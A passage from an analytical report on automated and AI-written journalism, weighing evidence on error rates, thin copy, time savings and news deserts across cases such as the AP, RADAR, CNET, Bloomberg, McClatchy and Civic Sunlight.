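| Associated Press earnings reports, from 2014 | Company figures | Spot checks after early testing | 3,000 to 4,000 a quarter | Thin copy |
| RADAR local stories, from 2018 | Public datasets | Local journalists, but not always | About 8,000 a month | Thin copy |
| CNET finance explainers, 2022–23 | Editors' outlines | Editors | 77 | False facts |
| Gannett school sports, 2023 | Match scores | Gannett did not say | At least dozens | Broken templates, thin copy |
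| Civic Sunlight newsletters, from 2024 | Council meetings | Nobody at first | About 20 towns | False facts |
| Bloomberg summaries, from 2025 | Bloomberg's own articles | Journalists | No figure | False facts, lost attribution |
| McClatchy rewrites, 2026 | Its reporters' stories | The same reporters | No figure | Thin copy, mixed-up sources |
| Quartz website, 2026 | Mostly other outlets' stories | No clear account | 52 in one day | Thin copy |

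### The Associated Press and share trading

AP reporters used to write about 300 earnings stories a quarter by hand, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. In July 2014 the agency began producing them with templates from Automated Insights and figures from Zacks Investment Research. Testing turned up a fair number of errors, and the AP worked with both suppliers to fix the causes, White reports in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an article on the AP's website. The AP then let the program publish stories without a person reading each one and made only occasional spot checks, according to the Tow Center's *For News Organizations*, a chapter of a guide to automated journalism.

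*Potentials*, another chapter of the Tow Center's guide, gives figures from Lou Ferrara, the AP vice president who defended the system after the Netflix mistake. He said the error rate had fallen from about 7% to about 1%, mostly because typos and transposed digits had disappeared. If these are shares of stories, 300 handwritten reports would have included 21 with an error, and 3,700 automated ones would include 37. The AP would then have published more faulty stories in total, even though each story was much less likely to contain an error.

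The 1% error rate is hard to confirm. The Tow Center found that a Google search for corrections to Automated Insights stories returned thousands of results, most for small errors such as where a company was based. At up to 4,000 stories a quarter, that rate would have produced at most about 240 faulty stories in the first year and a half. But many websites carry the same AP story, so thousands of results could come from a few hundred corrections.

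Even the correct stories lacked depth. Simmons (2017), writing for Stanford's business school, reprints one about the snack maker Inventure Foods. It reports a quarterly loss of $2.6 million, or 13 cents a share, when analysts had expected a profit of 3 cents a share. It also gives the company's revenue, the revenue forecast and the change in the share price. It doesn't explain why the company lost money, which a shareholder would want to know.

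Such stories still had an effect. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu studied 2,433 smaller companies whose earnings the AP had not covered before automation. The AP added companies in stages over a year, so the researchers could compare share trading in newly covered companies with trading in those not yet covered. The AP added the companies because coverage had become cheap, not because they had become more newsworthy, so any change in trading probably came from the stories.

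After automated coverage of a company began, trading in its shares in the two days around an earnings announcement rose by 11% on average. Investors could also buy or sell more of the shares without moving the price. The stories appeared hours after the company's press release and contained only public information. Blankespoor suspects the stories reached casual investors who had not been following the company, though she could not see who read them.

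The AP helped with the research, according to Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016), but this is unlikely to have affected the trading records. The larger limitation is that more trading does not mean better decisions. Someone who bought Inventure shares after reading only the figures still did not know what had gone wrong at the company. The study is good evidence that accurate but thin copy can be useful to people who previously had no coverage, at least when the numbers are most of what they need.

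### RADAR and the local papers

RADAR, a British agency, writes one story template per dataset and fills it in for each area. It aimed to produce up to 30,000 stories a month, according to PA Media Group's *Trial of automated news service underway*. CJR (2019) reports that it was averaging about 8,000 a month, with five data reporters and two editors. One newspaper editor has mentioned datasets with figures for 150 areas. If every template covered that many, 8,000 stories would require about 53 templates a month, or 11 per reporter. Each reporter could then spend about two working days on a template, far more than a local journalist could spend on one version of the story.

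Thäsler-Kordonouri and Barling (2023), in *Automated Journalism in UK Local Newsrooms*, interviewed two RADAR employees and nine journalists and editors who used the service. The journalists generally found the stories readable and the topics relevant, since crime, health and planning figures matter to local readers. But they called the copy "a bit dry" and complained of "loads of numbers bombarding readers". The stories sounded generic because one template had to suit many places, and most had no people in them. Journalists often added a quotation from a local official, or led with a resident's experience and used the figures to support it.

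Some newsrooms skipped this step. One editor said that in many of the company's newsrooms the copy ran "as it arrives from RADAR untouched". Another said the choice of stories depended partly on "how desperate we are" in a quiet week. So one newsroom could expand a RADAR story that another published unchanged.

The journalists worried less about accuracy. Most trusted the data because it came from official bodies, and trusted RADAR because of its link to the Press Association. They rarely traced the figures back to their source, so few would have noticed if RADAR had misread a column. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that the stories were right.

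The service gave interviewees data that could take up to a month to get through a freedom of information request, and several said they now published more data-based stories on a wider range of subjects. The interviewees were all regular users, however, so the study would have missed any newsroom that had tried the service and given it up.

### Gannett and CNET

In August 2023 Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, began publishing automated reports of high school games. Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) reports that *The Columbus Dispatch* and other Gannett papers ran dozens of them within a few days. The software worked from simple box scores, and critics mocked one football report for omitting player names and for the phrase "close encounter of the athletic kind". A report of a 2–1 soccer match printed blank template fields in place of the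 teams' mascots. Gannett paused the project and did not tell Axios whether anyone had reviewed the reports before publication.

The software came from Lede AI, an Ohio company. In *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, Loewinger interviewed its co-founder Jay Allred, who said people had written every word in the company's database and that bugs in code for the Gannett launch had caused the unfilled fields. Loewinger had found the "close encounter" phrase, or something like it, in more than 140 of that year's articles in Allred's own publication, *Richland Source*. Allred conceded that the phrase had been in the system for years. It apparently caused little trouble until a national publisher used it in several cities at once.

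The scores came from ScoreStream, a service where fans often enter them, so a fan's mistake could go straight into a published report. Allred himself asked what would have happened if the software had been writing about arrests instead of football.

CNET, a technology news site, had a more serious accuracy problem. In November 2022 its personal finance team began a test in which an in-house AI engine drafted 77 short explainers. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts, according to the editor-in-chief, quoted in Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026). After critics found factual errors in one article, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41 of them (53%). A small number needed "substantial correction", while several others had lesser faults such as vague language, incomplete company names or transposed numbers. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*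 reports that some articles also needed changes because of plagiarism.

CNET's machine-written explainers contained transposed digits, an error that the AP's older template software had mostly eliminated. CNET's editors had worked on every draft and still let these errors through. Without a similar audit of 77 human-written explainers, nobody can say how much worse the machine's drafts were.

### Summaries of finished stories

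An in-house article is better source material for a language model than an outline, because reporters have already gathered the facts and editors have checked them. Bloomberg News began putting AI summaries on its articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). In one case, the article correctly reported when President Trump would announce car tariffs, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs.

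The Washington Times (2025) also reports that one summary wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed a steel mill owner's plans, and that Bloomberg removed another because it gave the timing of tariffs without attribution. Both errors fit the pattern of lost or altered claims in summaries, and in both cases the correct version was in the article just below.

Bloomberg said that 99% of its summaries met its standards and that journalists could remove any summary before or after publication. The company did not say how many summaries it had published, so the 99% figure cannot be checked against its 36 corrections. Those corrections would make up the other 1% only if it had published about 3,600 summaries. If it had published many more, either the failure rate was below 1% or some faulty summaries had stayed up.

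McClatchy's rewriting tool, which is built on Anthropic's Claude, can produce very thin versions of its reporters' stories. Gizmodo's *Newspaper company allegedly puts humans' bylines on AI articles* describes one from Pennsylvania with two short paragraphs and five bullet points, based on an original with nearly 1,200 words and six detailed graphics. The summary links to the original, but readers who don't follow the link miss much of what the reporter found.

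The tool has also introduced errors. Besides the *Sacramento Bee* article that mixed up different women's accounts, Setty reports that the paper's evening roundups have confused the days of the week. According to The Washington Times (2026), AI use at another McClatchy paper, the *Idaho Statesman*, led it to report falsely in 2025 that a local brewery was closing, and the brewery's sales plunged.

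Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, describes the newsroom's experiment with "cheats", which are 150-word news summaries. An error got through despite the newsroom's safeguards.

### Whole articles from a model

For a month in 2025 the Italian daily *Il Foglio* sold an entirely AI-written supplement with its main paper. Eidosmedia's *Robo-Journalists* (2025) quotes *The Guardian*'s judgment that the articles were clear and had no obvious grammatical errors, but that none in the news pages directly quoted a person. After two weeks an Italian commentator found missing details, gaps in context and occasional errors in names and dates. Eidosmedia sells AI tools to publishers and is reporting other people's opinions, so this is weak evidence of how often each fault occurred. The missing quotations are easier to interpret, because a newspaper can't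 quote people it hasn't interviewed unless it takes their words from somewhere else or makes them up.

Taking material from elsewhere is much quicker than interviewing people. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one byline on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Waugh estimates the writer's output at about 20,000 words a day and describes most of the site's AI-assisted copy as rewrites from other sources. Over an eight-hour day, 52 articles would leave about nine minutes to choose, produce and check each one. That may be enough time to compare a short rewrite with its source, but it leaves almost none to check whether the source was right.

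Some of the worst failures happened when the model lacked the source it needed. Tobitt describes a May 2026 article in the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* that contained invented experts and quotations. A journalist had wanted an AI tool to summarise experts' comments from an earlier article, but the tool never received that article and made up its summary. *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs and suspended the journalist because its rules did not allow AI to write articles.

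A year earlier another Danish paper, *Politiken*, printed a fact box with errors about an author's books and prizes. The paper has a tool that builds such boxes from its own archive, but someone used a general AI tool instead, and nobody checked the result. In both cases a suitable source existed, and a program that produced no text without it would have prevented the errors.

A supplier can spread errors to several papers at once. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI for the syndication company King Features. The *Sun-Times* said it had inserted the supplement without review by its editors, much as some local papers ran RADAR stories without editing them.

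### Town meetings in Maine

Tom Cochran and David Mortlock founded Civic Sunlight after moving to a small town in Maine, where they did not have time to watch council meetings. Language models pick out the main points of each meeting and write all the text of a free newsletter, which links to the matching moments in the video. CJR's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025) reports that after ten months the service covered about 20 towns in Maine and nearby states and had more than 1,000 subscribers.

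In November 2024 the newsletter for Concord, New Hampshire, reported that the city council had approved funding for a sports field and a library activity centre. But the council had only discussed the field, and it had funded the centre years earlier. The error about the field presented something unsettled as settled, like changing "may be dangerous" to "is dangerous". It matters more than a misspelt name because a resident who opposed the spending might think it was too late to object.

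Cochran put the model's accuracy at 90% to 95%. If he meant individual statements and the errors were independent, only 35% to 60% of newsletters with ten statements would be entirely correct, compared with 90% to 95% if he meant whole newsletters. Cochran thought even a 5% error rate was a problem in something the public reads.

He and Mortlock then partnered with the *Midcoast Villager*, a local newspaper whose reporters use the summaries to decide which meetings to look into. An invented approval matters less there, because a reporter who finds it interesting will check it before publishing. The paper also gets some information about towns it has never had the staff to cover.

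The Beacon, a nonprofit news organisation, spent part of 2025 trying to use AI tools to turn records of Kansas and Missouri statehouse meetings into story ideas. It found that many of the tools could not yet follow committee meetings the way it had hoped. Reporters used them instead for smaller jobs, such as checking what had happened at past school board meetings. Newer models may well do better.

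### What lists of mistakes leave out

Tobitt's running list of AI failures in journalism for Press Gazette is useful for learning how errors happen, but not how often, because it leaves out the stories that newsrooms published without problems. Ten known errors would be a 1% rate at a publisher with 1,000 automated stories and a 0.01% rate at one with 100,000. The list could also grow just because more newsrooms use AI or more people look for mistakes.

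The list is biased towards faults that are easy to see. *The Telegraph*, *Marie Claire Australia* and a Facebook post from Bristol Live are on it because they seem to have published a chatbot's remarks to its user. Any reader could spot these remarks, although they did little harm. False quotations also tend to be discovered, because the person quoted can object. But when a story leaves out an important fact, the people it misleads have no reason to complain, because they don't know about the fact.

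Corrections records show almost nothing about whether stories lack depth. Newspapers correct false statements, so a story that reports Inventure Foods' loss without explaining it would not need a correction for that omission. Readers could have learned very little from the 52 Quartz articles even if none contained an error. A publisher could therefore have an excellent corrections record because its stories seldom include anything difficult to report.

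Newsrooms can fix errors without publishing a correction, so a count of corrections can miss them. The *Sacramento Bee* ran no correction when it changed its sentence about the women's accounts, which Setty calls an apparent violation of McClatchy's own policy.

The most informative results come from checking every article. CNET issued 41 corrections in 77 articles. A Dutch journalist checked 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, the former head of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, and could not verify quotations in 15 of them (28%). Vandermeersch had relied on AI summaries of reports. Both checks give error rates, but these are probably higher than average because people had already found faults in CNET's work and may have had doubts about the blog. Checking a random sample of a newsroom's automated stories against their sources would give a fairer figure.

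### Does automation free reporters for deeper work?

Publishers have promised since 2014 that automation would give reporters more time. In Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, Ferrara said it would let AP journalists spend more time on beat reporting and developing sources. McClatchy makes a similar promise about its rewriting tool. For the promise to come true, automation has to save more time than checking takes, and publishers have to use the remaining time for reporting.

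The evidence that automation saves time is fairly good, but the savings are often smaller than they sound. *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold* reports that the AP freed 20% of its staff time, but in White's article, the editor in charge says automation freed about 20% of the time staff had spent producing earnings reports. If, for illustration, those reports had taken a quarter of the business staff's time, the saving would be 5% of the total. At Bergens Tidende, automation saved only an estimated one to five minutes a story.

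Whether checking uses up the saving depends on how many stories a newsroom publishes. Suppose it used to write n stories by hand at w minutes each, and now checks N automated stories at c minutes each. It saves time only if

N × c < n × w

A newsroom that spends 60 minutes on each of ten stories spends 600 minutes in total. If software writes the stories and each takes six minutes to check, the same ten take 60 minutes, saving 540. But if the newsroom publishes 100 stories instead, checking them takes 600 minutes, so it saves no time overall.

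The AP avoided this problem when it raised its output more than tenfold by testing its templates and then checking only a few stories. That is reasonable for software that repeats the same sentences, but risky for a language model, which can make a new mistake in every story. Setty argues that McClatchy's tool has created extra work, since reporters must look for errors they would never have made themselves. The press team at *Science* reached a similar conclusion about its summaries.

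The argument is weakest on how publishers use any remaining time. White quotes the AP as planning to put more reporters on exclusive and investigative stories, but gives no count of such stories before and after. A small example from *Richland Source* supports the promise. Its one full-time sports reporter covers the biggest game, two colleagues cover others, and Lede AI writes briefs on three more. An editor can then phone the coaches and add to the briefs.

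The best measurements come from Reach, the British newspaper group whose Guten tool rewrites stories for its different titles. In *The hollowing out of local newspapers*, Bisiani, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) studied 27 Reach papers. They analysed 55,332 articles from 2019, 2022 and 2025, according to *Is local news actually hollowing out?*, a discussion of the research. Original content fell from 79.7% to 56.5% of the total, and local coverage fell from 66.5% to 51.5%. King's College London reports that original local reporting on subjects such as health, politics and crime halved.

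If Reach had spent its savings mainly on local reporting, these figures should have risen, or at least fallen more slowly. Instead, the decline sped up after 2024, when Reach introduced Guten. But Reach also opened a central content hub that year and had been moving editorial work into regional offices well before then. With only one sample year after 2024, the study can't separate the software's effect from the reorganisation's. Without the tool, Reach might have cut local reporting even further.

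At McClatchy, the evidence is about intentions. CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the Bee's 40 journalists have withheld their bylines from stories produced by its AI tool. Their union says McClatchy designed the tool to increase the volume of content. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* reports that a McClatchy vice president promoted it to staff as "a powerful addition to our toolbox". In May 2026, journalists at four McClatchy papers in Washington state held a one-day strike. Among other things, they wanted the freedom to write stories "that take time" without being punished for failing to produce clickbait, according to OPB's *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (2026).

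The unions were negotiating over pay and jobs, so their account of the company's motives is not neutral. But reporters would have little reason to strike for reporting time if they had already gained plenty of it.

Quartz is harder to judge. Its website depends on rapid AI-assisted rewrites, but Waugh notes that its newsletters appear to contain original journalism and that it recently launched a six-part investigative podcast. The cheap articles may help pay for that work, or the company may think websites no longer earn enough to justify reporting. Quartz has not published a budget, which would settle the question.

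Automation can therefore free some time, especially when software writes routine stories from reliable data. This does not guarantee deeper reporting, because managers may instead publish more stories or employ fewer people. A publisher that promises deeper reporting could support that claim by counting its original stories before and after introducing the software, as Bisiani and colleagues did for Reach.

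### Thin coverage or none

The strongest case for thin automated news is that many places have hardly any news coverage, and a bare report may be better than none. This argument holds even if automation doesn't free anyone's time. The Medill Local News Initiative (2025) counted 213 American counties without a local news source and another 1,524 with only one. It estimates that about 50 million people have little or no access to local news. In Britain, the Public Interest News Foundation's *UK Local News Report* (2025) counted 27 districts as news deserts and another 80 in which one publisher has a monopoly.

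The number of journalists in Maine has fallen from 2,600 to just over 700 in 25 years, according to CJR, and nobody could send a reporter to every public meeting in the state. A resident who learns from two plain sentences that the council will vote on water charges next month can go to the meeting and ask the questions a reporter would have asked. The results from share trading support the case for such brief reports, because the AP had previously ignored 57% of the companies it came to cover, and the AP's figures evidently reached people who could use them.

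But the places with the most to gain are also the least able to catch mistakes. The *Concord Monitor* pointed out that the city council had not approved the two projects. In a town with no newspaper, the false report might have gone uncorrected until a councillor or an attentive resident noticed it. Thin coverage is better than none only if its facts are usually right. Linking each item to the recording, as Civic Sunlight does, helps because any reader with a few minutes can check it.

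Automation also needs records, which are often scarce in places with few reporters. An editor told Thäsler-Kordonouri and Barling that data was far more plentiful for England than for the rest of the United Kingdom, and that RADAR covered some areas better than others. A town that doesn't record its meetings would get nothing from Civic Sunlight. Cochran said that news deserts, where the service is most valuable, are also the hardest places to build a business.

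Sometimes a publisher has caused the gap that its software fills. Gannett launched its automated sports reports in the first football season after it closed ThisWeek Community News, a group of suburban papers near Columbus with award-winning coverage of local sport. Axios reports that the company had shed nearly half its workforce since a merger in 2019. Readers in those suburbs may have preferred an automated score to nothing, but reporters had been covering local sport for them a few months earlier. Gannett would probably have closed the papers for financial reasons anyway, and no evidence shows that it closed them because software was available.

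The argument also applies to only some deployments. It fits council meetings that no reporter attends, school matches that no newspaper would cover, and small companies that the AP had ignored, but not Bloomberg's summaries, McClatchy's rewrites or most of the articles on Quartz's website, which started from stories that somebody had already reported. Readers could already choose a fuller version of those stories, so the machine's version needs some other advantage, such as saving them time.
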